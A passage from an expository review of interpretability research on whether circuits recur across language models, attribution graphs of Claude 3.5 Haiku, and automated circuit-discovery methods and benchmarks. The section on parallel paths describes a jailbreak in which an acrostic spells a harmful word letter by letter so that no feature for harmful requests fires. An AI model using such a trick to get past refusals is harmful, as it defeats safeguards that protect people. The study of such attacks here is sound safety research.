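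This editing worked for 89% of the cases tested with the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of those with months, counting only changes to a higher last digit. Changes to a lower digit usually failed because the head favours later items in general, which the last-digit features don't explain. For days and letters, the features didn't work at all.

On ordinary text, Pythia-1.4B's strongest successor head also helped to complete acronyms, and incrementing accounted for only 38.2% of its reduction in loss. A role found in many models may therefore describe only part of what each head does.

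### Whether the algorithm is the same

Two models can contain the same kinds of head and still rely on them differently. Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm for IOI by splitting it into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers away from it, and writing the answer. For each step, they calculated

share = effect of ablating the expected heads ÷ effect of ablating everything that could affect the same target

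In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed stable throughout training, even when individual heads changed roles. The models differed in small ways. For example, the circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reached a much less favourable result by comparing model families. The study covers Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP units. Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns, ablated each group, and measured how often the model's top prediction was still the right name. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

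| Heads ablated on IOI | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Xu tested four tasks on three models and reports that no two of the 12 combinations had the same main type of head with an effect of comparable size. This holds only if "comparable" is read strictly. On a task about which person lives in which city, ablating previous-token heads lowered OLMo's score by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38, which looks like a recurrence.

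For Pythia, the two studies seem to conflict. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers and copy suppression heads make most of the direct contribution to the answer, but Xu found that ablating name movers in Pythia 1B slightly improved its accuracy. Compensation may explain the difference, because Xu measured the effect of ablation after later components had responded to it. When Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model, on average, scored the wrong name above the correct one.

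The labels are also uncertain. Xu counts a head as S-inhibition if it attends from the last word to the repeated name, but a copy suppression head that lowers the repeated name's score would also meet this criterion. In Xu's study, GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher score only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study. This difference suggests a problem with how Xu ran GPT-2 small, though that model isn't one of the three in the table.

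The same algorithm can also recur with different components. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads, performs induction by a mechanism similar to the one in transformers. *Weight Patching* (2026) found a looser similarity across six instruction-following tasks. Attention heads mostly gathered and routed information, while neurons mostly stored it and carried out the instruction. But the most important heads and neurons differed considerably from task to task, and this division of roles is too broad to count as a shared algorithm.

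### A shared subspace in six language models

Schiffman looks for shared information instead of shared heads. His method finds directions in the residual stream along which the model's activations vary and to which its answer is sensitive. It takes the strongest directions in the product H Jᵀ, where the rows of H are a layer's activations on different prompts and the rows of J show how the answer responds to changes in those activations. He calls the span of these directions a core, and tests it by keeping only the core, removing it or reversing it.

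He applied this to GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. For subject–verb agreement, a single direction in a late layer was enough in every model. The score below is the probability that the model leans more towards a plural verb on a plural prompt than on a singular one, so 0.5 is chance:

| What Schiffman did to the direction | Score in the six models |
|---|---|
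| Kept only this direction | At least 0.91 |
| Removed it | At most 0.25 |
| Reversed it | At most 0.10 |

After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. It also caused agreement errors in longer generated text, including with verbs not used to find the direction.

A prompt's position along this direction was similar from model to model, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. Some correlation is expected because all six models can tell singular from plural. That shared ability doesn't explain all of it, since the correlation stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of whether the subject and the distracting noun were plural.

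Different models can hold matching content in subspaces that point in different directions. In three tiny transformers trained on the same artificial sequences, the core subspaces lay at angles of 75 to 90 degrees to each other, yet their contents matched almost perfectly after a linear mapping. Researchers therefore can't simply copy a direction from one model into another.

Indirect object identification (IOI) needed two cores, one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the last word. Together they had between 16 and 143 dimensions, at most 4.8% of the residual stream's width. Keeping only the two cores preserved the behaviour, reversing either one switched the answer, and removing both brought performance close to chance. The positions of the cores are consistent with the circuit in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads connect those two positions.

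Schiffman then fitted a linear map A from the first core to the second:

predicted state at the last word = its average + A × (state at the repeated name − its average)

The study fitted a map, A, on ordinary runs and used it to predict what would happen at the last word if the state at the repeated name were swapped for its counterpart from a sentence that repeated the other name. A model's own map predicted 77% of the response on average. A map from another model predicted 60% when translated into the target model's coordinates, and none of it when the translation was scrambled.

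This is direct evidence that a finding from one model can predict another model's internal response, but it doesn't establish that the two models use the same heads or even the same algorithm. The map A summarises everything that happens between the two positions, and it could look the same whether the model rules out the repeated name or selects the other one. The result is therefore compatible with McDougall and colleagues' finding that heads in Llama 2 have less clear-cut roles on IOI than heads in GPT-2 small. Both tasks also involve a choice between two answers, which makes a compact description easier to find.

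### What a theory of generalisation would have to state

Most circuit studies don't specify which other models their findings should apply to. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that a theory should predict this from a model's design, its starting weights and its training data. It should also specify in which respect two mechanisms correspond. Trott proposes five:

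- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these, development and position, on previous-token attention in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. Strong attention to the previous token appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens in every run, slightly earlier in the larger models. The layer where it appeared varied a good deal, even between runs of the same size. Development was therefore a better guide than position, although Trott measured only attention, not what the heads contribute to predictions.

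Trott argues that a theory would still be needed even if automated tools could find the circuit in each new model, because researchers would need a way to describe how thousands of such circuits resemble each other. Trott accepts that having the same function is probably the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same, but argues that agreement in the other respects makes a match more convincing.

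The results from Li and Subramani and Xu suggest that a theory would also have to specify the unit of analysis, since analyzing whole components and analyzing neurons lead to opposite conclusions about consistency and specificity. It would need to distinguish between a model containing components with a given role and relying on them, because a model can contain name movers and barely depend on them for IOI.

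The recurrence of roles has the broadest support of the four claims. Researchers have found induction, successor and copy suppression heads in several model families, and in Pythia these roles persist through training even as the heads filling them change. The subspace results passed a stricter test, in which a map from one model predicted the response of another, but they come from one study of only two tasks. The evidence for a shared algorithm comes mostly from IOI in the Pythia family, and results from other families are mixed. Shared components are easy to find but mean little until researchers check that unrelated tasks don't need them just as much.

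## Which mechanisms reappeared in attribution graphs of production models

Researchers found most of the mechanisms described so far in models they chose because they were small or openly available. Attribution graphs are the best published evidence of whether the same mechanisms occur in production models, the ones companies sell. But a mechanism can be missing from a graph because the model lacks it or because the method can't show it.

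Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues published their case studies of it in March 2025, about five months after Anthropic released the model. Kamath and colleagues and Luger and colleagues also studied it, as did Gurnee and colleagues in their work on line breaks, first published in October 2025. Anthropic reports using attribution graphs as one of several practical tools in its alignment assessment of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, but that assessment was a safety check and didn't catalogue the model's mechanisms. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now more than two years old, so its graphs can't establish how current models work.

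Lindsey and colleagues list the structures they saw repeatedly, mostly with words such as "often" and "several instances" rather than counts. Compared with the mechanisms from earlier circuits, the graphs show the following:

| Mechanism in earlier circuits | Status in Haiku's graphs | What the graphs show |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel paths to one answer | Reappeared | Several paths on almost every prompt |
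| Partial rules that add up | Reappeared | Separate paths for a sum's rough size and its last digit |
| Inhibition | Changed | Features that switch off other features, instead of redirecting an attention head |
| Suppression of a likely answer | Changed | Late features that lower a token, even if it doesn't occur earlier in the text |
| Mover heads | Mostly not visible | That information moved between positions, but not why a head attended there |
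| Backup components | Not visible | Only features that are active in one undamaged run |
| Effects of normalisation | Not visible | Nothing, because the method holds the normalisation fixed |

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", giving it a probability of 98%. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model gets there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and also signs that it memorised a similar sentence.

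They first sorted the active features by hand into groups with similar roles. The "Texas" group contains features for various Texan subjects, including one for law and government in the state, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. The "say Austin" group contains features that strongly raise the score of "Austin", such as one that is active on text about landmarks in central Texas. The graph then shows these steps:

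1. The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activate the "Texas" features.
2. In parallel, the "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general ("say a capital").
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together raise the score of "Austin", both directly and by activating the "say Austin" features.

There is also a shortcut, an edge that runs from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

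To test the graph, the researchers inhibited one group of features at a time in the real model by setting the features to −2 times their normal activity. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model gave other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

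Changes in the answer are better evidence than changes in other features. During these tests, the researchers hold the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on features before that layer match the graph by construction, but the procedure does not guarantee that the answer will change as predicted.

In a second test, they replaced the "Texas" features with features taken from similar prompts about other places. The strength is a multiple of the inserted features' original activity:

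| Inserted in place of "Texas" | City in the source prompt | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This result is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin", but the two-step path outweighed it. The test doesn't measure how much each path normally contributes, because the inserted features were stronger than usual. Features for places outside the United States had to be inserted at much greater strength, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest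 that these features fit less naturally into a circuit handling a US state.

### Convergent paths

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" affects "say Austin" directly and through "Texas", and both routes push "say Austin" in the same direction. Biologists call this a coherent feedforward loop. In a second loop, "Texas" affects the output directly and through "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues often saw such convergent paths and note that the same pattern is common in biological systems.

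An edge in an attribution graph is the source feature's activity multiplied by a weight:

edge from *s* to *t* = activity of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

To compare routes of different lengths, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a route is the product of its edges. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other is

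A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers routes of two steps, A³ routes of three, and so on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas" and 0.1 of the input to "say Austin", while "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin". The output "Austin" gets 0.7 of its input from "say Austin" and 0.2 directly from "Texas". The routes from "Dallas" to the output are then:

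| Route | Strength |
|---|---|
| Through "Texas" and "say Austin" | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Through "Texas" only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Through "say Austin" only (the shortcut) | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 |

The shortcut provides 0.07 of a total of 0.51, or about 14%. Because this measure ignores signs, a route that opposes the answer would count as much as one that supports it. Researchers need the signs of the original edges to tell whether a loop is coherent.

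Some shortcuts may look direct only because the graphs were built with cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to all later layers, so a single edge can stand for several steps in the model. In one comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features in the first layer, and it also hid a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" may likewise stand for a longer process.

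### Parallel paths

Lindsey and colleagues report that Haiku used several mechanisms in parallel on almost every prompt they investigated. Some compute separate parts of the answer, like the two paths for addition. Others promote competing answers.

In one medical prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes, and the model must choose another symptom to check for. Haiku's top answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder. Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word isn't in the prompt, along with weaker support for gallbladder and bile duct problems. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, Haiku's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder or bile duct problems.

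A rhyming poem shows the same pattern. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active before Haiku begins the next line. Given that next line up to its last word, the model chose "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features raised "habit" to 95%. The "habit" features were already active before the intervention, so they are a competing parallel path, although the output alone would suggest a backup taking over.

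Parallel paths can also produce an answer that the model doesn't represent as a whole. In one jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, Haiku had to combine the first letters of the words "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". Separate paths promoted each letter, and their effects combined only in the output, so there was no complete word inside the model to activate the features that recognise harmful requests. The model almost always got the first three letters right, but had about a 10% chance of ending the word wrongly, as in "BOMBO". As with the partial rules for addition, no single path contained the answer.

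### Features that are on by default

The clearest example of inhibition in Haiku involves questions about people. When a user asks in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. Outside the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". It has no information about Batkin in either case, so something about the chat format must inhibit guessing.

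Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's tendency to decline questions to a group of "can't answer" features. Features for the chat format activate this group on any question, so the model declines by default. A name also activates "unknown name" features by default, which strengthen the tendency to decline. For a familiar person such as Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit both groups, and the model can then name his sport, basketball.

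The interventions mostly supported this account. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes led to answers such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Interesting effects also generally required unusually strong interventions, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

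The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a well-known paper he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although Haiku couldn't supply a correct title. Inhibiting these features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer.

Here, the "known answer" features inhibit other features that hinder answering, whereas inhibition in the IOI circuit redirects a later head's attention. Haiku seems to use a similar double negative when it gives the opposite of "small" in English. Features for an English opening quotation mark inhibit features that would otherwise lower the score of "large".

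Circuits that work by inhibition are hard to find with attribution graphs, which by default include only active features. On the Jordan question, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive because they have been inhibited. The researchers found the circuit by comparing this question with the one about Batkin. Without a suitable second prompt, they might not have known which of the millions of inactive features to examine.

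### Features that lower the expected answer

The Dallas graph also includes a late feature that tends to be active when "Austin" is about to come next, yet its output weights strongly lower that token's score. The graph for the poem contains a similar feature for "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues often see these features in late layers and suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. They are unsure of the features' exact role, and don't know why there are so many or why they are prominent only in late layers.

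The effect resembles copy suppression, since the model suppresses an answer it is already predicting. But copy suppression by head 10.7 in GPT-2 small relies on attending to an earlier occurrence of the token, and neither "Austin" nor "rabbit" occurs earlier in these prompts. A transcoder feature reads the residual stream at a single position, so it can respond to a prediction forming there without an earlier copy. In this respect, the late features are closer to the suppression neurons near the end of other models.

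The same training incentive to correct overconfidence could produce both mechanisms, whether the confidence comes from copying or from a remembered fact. For Haiku, this is still a guess. The "rabbit" feature raises the scores of "ra" and "bit" while lowering the score of "rabbit", so it may also affect how the model splits the word into tokens.

Haiku could also have copy suppression heads. In an attribution graph, such a head would appear only as a negative influence of the earlier token on the output. The graph wouldn't show that the head attended to that token because the model was predicting it.

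### Moving information between positions

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so an edge from an earlier word to the output is consistent with a mover head but isn't enough to tell a name mover from an induction head.

In the jailbreak, Haiku complied for one sentence, then began the next with "However" and refused. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence appeared to promote "However". When the researchers set these features to zero and kept attention fixed, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change in response, the model went on complying. The features evidently mattered mainly because they changed where heads attended, an effect that the graph leaves out. Kamath and colleagues' method for attributing attention scores fills part of this gap.

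The graphs show roughly where in the model information moves. The last token position usually has features in every layer, while earlier positions often have them only in the early layers. This suggests that the model gathers the information it needs in the early layers, then does most of the remaining computation at the last position. Arithmetic circuits in open models follow a similar order. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the name movers copy names near the end of the model.

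Heads sometimes fetch information from unexpected tokens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku stores important information on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. In the poem, the features for the planned words "rabbit" and "habit" are active on the line break before the second line. When the researchers replaced these features with one for "green" at different tokens, only the change at the line break affected the last word. When they inserted a planned word into 25 random poems, the model ended the line with it in 70% of cases. However, they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied, so either the transcoder missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

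Features for harmful requests are also often active on the line breaks between a user's message and the model's reply. Earlier studies of other models found sentiment similarly stored on commas, and the dates of news headlines on the full stops after the headlines. Researchers who look only for heads attending to content words could miss information stored this way.

Gurnee and colleagues report that, in the line-breaking task, Haiku adds up token lengths to count the characters in a line. Attention heads then "twist" the curve that represents this count to estimate how much room is left. The mover heads described earlier do nothing closely similar, since they mostly copy a token's identity to another position.

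### What an undamaged run hides

In a normal run, a dormant backup component's features are either inactive, so the graph omits them, or too weak to survive pruning, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes. The absence of backups from Haiku's graphs is therefore not evidence that Haiku lacks them. To look for them, researchers would have to damage the model and check which features became more active.

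Holding the attention patterns fixed also hides backup heads that work by changing where they attend, like the backup name movers in IOI. A graph can't predict this change, even if it includes the information those heads would copy.

The method also holds the final normalisation fixed, so if Haiku has entropy neurons or self-repair through normalisation, the edges of an attribution graph would reflect little or none of their effect.

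### The greater-than task with a new tool

Haiku's graphs differ from the GPT-2 small circuits in model, tasks and method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* helps to isolate the effect of the method, because it applies cross-layer transcoders to a model and task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already studied. On prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", they had found neurons in GPT-2 small that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years.

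Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and drew a graph for the 1711 prompt. From the features with the most influence on the ten likeliest answers, the researchers picked out those that were especially clear or interesting. They then varied the starting year and measured each feature's direct effect on every possible ending, adding up what the feature writes to all later layers. Four of the features behave as follows:

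| Feature | Effect on the ending year | Dependence on the starting year |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Raises years after about 12, especially those above 60 | No clear pattern |
| 407684 | Raises years above about 15 and strongly lowers earlier ones | No clear pattern |
| 451291 | Mostly raises years above 39 | No effect for some starting years |
| 461858 | Raises years from 10 to about 30 and lowers later ones | Active only for starting years from 6 to 14 |

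The most influential feature, 425104, raises 62 even when the war began in 1790, so it isn't really a comparison. This hardly matters for a war that began in 1711, because almost any large number is a valid ending. GPT-2 small does take the starting year into account, so other features must supply that information. Feature 461858 does this within a narrow range, and Goodfire suggests that there may be many similar features for other ranges.

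Changing the method can therefore make one mechanism look quite different. A comparison that individual neurons compute over many starting years appears instead as a mixture of fixed preferences and narrow rules. Transcoders can similarly break up a geometric representation. If the same happens in Haiku, some of the partial rules in its graphs may reflect the transcoder more than the model.

The control is imperfect because Goodfire chose features using a single prompt, while Hanna, Liu and Variengien combined results from many. Features that matter for 1711 may therefore look less general than neurons chosen across all starting years. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect in isolation, which may explain why some features seem more selective in ordinary text. For example, feature 407684 is active just before the largest number in a sequence, including in lists of prices and percentages.

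The two methods give the same broad outline. In the graph, information flows from the starting year to the last position, where late layers favour larger numbers. Goodfire also found features for whether a number is odd or even, though picking a later year doesn't require this information.

### Replications in open models

Other groups soon applied the method to open models. In the joint review from August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues describe two public software libraries and Goodfire's own version. One library supports Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. By then, users had made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on the website Neuronpedia.

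The review reports that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense and showed both expected and unexpected mechanisms, though they had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. The models were much smaller than Haiku, so their behaviours were often less interesting.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe one of the libraries, *circuit-tracer*, which works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. They use it to trace how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after "The keys on the cabinet". One feature in the circuit seems to activate at the end of plural subjects.

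The library's first release used a separate transcoder for each layer, so the findings reproduced with it don't all depend on Anthropic's cross-layer design. They still rely on fixed attention patterns, though, and Hanna and colleagues say that these graphs often miss features relevant to attention. Agreement between the replications and the study of Haiku therefore strengthens the case for parallel paths, which the method can detect, but adds little evidence about mover heads or backups.

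### A selected set of prompts

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published successful cases they found interesting. They describe these cases as existence proofs from a biased sample. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, and the researchers simplified each graph by hand before explaining it.

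The method works poorly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, long chains of internal reasoning, obscure names and disguised wording. In one disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the request itself were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The method is also poor at explaining how a model copies an answer from the prompt or why it didn't do something, where mover heads and inhibition would matter most. How often a mechanism appears in the published graphs is therefore weak evidence of how often the model uses it.

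We have some reason to trust the successful cases, because the researchers labelled and grouped the features before testing them and their interventions rarely failed. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature. These checks support individual connections on particular prompts.

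The August 2025 review calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts about states and capitals in general, so establishing a general rule takes more evidence. The five swaps go somewhat further, since they show that other places can fill the same role on the Dallas prompt.

Recognising the same mechanism on two prompts is difficult. When Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared, multilingual groups were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. In another test, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Transcoders had apparently split "say during" into several more specific features. A simple count of features shared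 between graphs would therefore understate how often a mechanism recurs. Lindsey and colleagues instead group similar features by hand, which relies on their judgement. The August 2025 review proposes merging graphs from many prompts automatically, which would make it easier to find rules that hold for more than one prompt.

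## How much of the work automated methods can do

To study a circuit by hand, researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, locate the components responsible, work out what each one does, and test the resulting account. Software now does most of the work of locating components, and language models can suggest what a component does, with uneven results. People still do much of the remaining work.

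| Step | In the IOI study | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behaviour | Wang and colleagues picked a task GPT-2 small could do | Still people |
| Build prompts | 15 templates, plus sentences with three names | Mostly people, though programs fill in the templates |
| Locate components | Path patching, working back from the output | Automated search |
| Name their roles | Attention patterns and copying tests | Language models, with people checking |
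| Test the account | Faithfulness, completeness and new sentences | Software measures faithfulness, but often fails to test a role properly |

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the locating step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and each connection from an earlier node to a later one as an edge. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. For each edge into a node, it does the following:

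1. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from the full model's, using the KL divergence.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found by hand. These edges included all five component types in their circuit.

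ACDC did less well on IOI. It missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, and it found them only at very small thresholds when it used the KL divergence. In another test, the order in which ACDC visited the edges changed the result.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which is slow in a large model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, instead estimated the effect of patching each edge:

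estimated effect = (value on corrupted prompt − value on clean prompt) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the measured score changes when the edge's value changes slightly on the clean prompt. An edge normally carries a vector, so the method multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Scoring all the edges takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the whole model. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest scores.

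The estimate assumes that the score changes along a straight line. If the score is nearly flat at the clean prompt, an important edge can look irrelevant. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, usually five. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, instead added a term for how quickly the gradient changes.

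To see how the methods differ, suppose an edge carries a single number z, which is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is 1.6z − 0.25z². The gradient is then 1.6 − 0.5z, which is only 0.1 on the clean prompt.

| Method | Calculation | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the edge | 1.35 − 2.55 | −1.2 |
| Attribution patching | (1 − 3) × 0.1 | −0.2 |
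| Integrated gradients, five points | (1 − 3) × average of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Second-order correction | −0.2 + ½ × (1 − 3)² × (−0.5) | −1.2 |

Researchers who used attribution patching and kept only edges with an effect of at least 0.5 would discard this one by mistake. The last method is exact here only because the invented curve is a parabola. The example also assumes that z moves in equal steps as EAP-IG blends the prompts, which needn't be true in a real model.

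Zhang and Wang use the size of the correction as a warning. In the example, the correction is five times the original estimate, so the estimate is unreliable. They propose scoring all components with little compute and correcting only those with a large warning value. On Llama 3.1 8B, a five-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%. They also found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, so looking only at the patched component doesn't reveal it.

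More accurate estimates of patching effects don't necessarily give better circuits. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues found that attribution patching only weakly matched real patching (R² = 0.27), yet the method still recovered known circuits well. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG didn't consistently estimate patching effects more accurately than plain EAP, but it was better at picking out the few most important edges. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because it underestimated the importance of the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

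### Hand-built circuits as the answer key

To test these methods, Conmy et al. and Syed et al. compared the edges each method found with those in published, hand-built circuits. They counted an edge as a hit if it was in the published circuit and as a false alarm otherwise. By this measure, attribution patching beat ACDC on two of three tasks.

Testing automated methods against circuits that researchers found by hand is circular if those circuits are incomplete. Suppose a model uses 100 edges for a task and researchers have found 80 of them. An automated method that returns the same 80 gets a perfect score, while one that returns all 100 is scored as having 20 false positives. The researchers also used patching on the same kind of prompts, so they may have missed the same edges as the automated methods.

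Conmy and colleagues acknowledged this weakness. Their answer key for IOI had 1,041 edges, taken from a circuit that Wang and colleagues had themselves shown to be incomplete. Syed and colleagues add that the comparison is impossible for tasks nobody has studied yet, where automation would be most useful.

Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from attribution patching shared many components with the hand-built ones but weren't always faithful to the model's behavior. On IOI, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8.

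### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare methods without relying on human circuits. For each method, the benchmark takes circuits of several sizes, starting with 0.1% of the model's edges, and measures their faithfulness on a private test set. For IOI, this set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data. The benchmark then calculates two scores:

- **Circuit performance ratio (CPR):** the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better.
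- **Circuit–model distance (CMD):** the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower is better.

A method that leaves out the negative heads can push faithfulness above 1, which improves its CPR score but worsens its CMD score.

MIB does use an answer key in one test, but Mueller and colleagues made sure it was right by training a model to solve IOI with a circuit they knew in advance. A method scores 1 if it ranks every edge in the circuit above every edge outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and random rankings scored 0.44. Real patching of each edge scored only 0.28, even though the faster methods are meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real patching because it is slow, which may partly explain its low score. Testing edges one at a time may also poorly predict the effect of removing many together.

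In the original tests, EAP-IG did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later reported on an open competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Averaging the scores of several methods worked best on CPR. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this approach scored 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG.

Another entry did especially well on CMD. It repeated the scoring on resampled prompts and dropped edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. Many entries also covered only some of the models and tasks. The leaderboard stayed open after these results came out in November 2025, so the ranking may have changed.

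MIB measures how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour, but not whether anyone can explain it. It also depends on pairs of original and corrupted prompts that people designed.

All of these methods start from scratch on each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) may avoid this by using reinforcement learning to train a program to remove edges. The program found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours it had trained on, and worked on new behaviours without a fresh search.

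### Repeating the search can give another circuit

A researcher who runs an automated search twice may get two different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two Llama 3.2 models with 1 billion parameters. Their tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. Overlap here again means shared edges divided by all distinct edges in the two circuits:

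| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Predictions that differed from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled the same prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generated new prompts in the same way | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

It seems odd that resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than generating new ones. One likely reason is that resampling draws some prompts several times and leaves out about a third, so each search uses a less varied set. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement.

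Circuits in GPT-2 small were more stable and more accurate than those in the Llama models. Methods developed on GPT-2 small may therefore look more reliable than they would on the models people want to understand.

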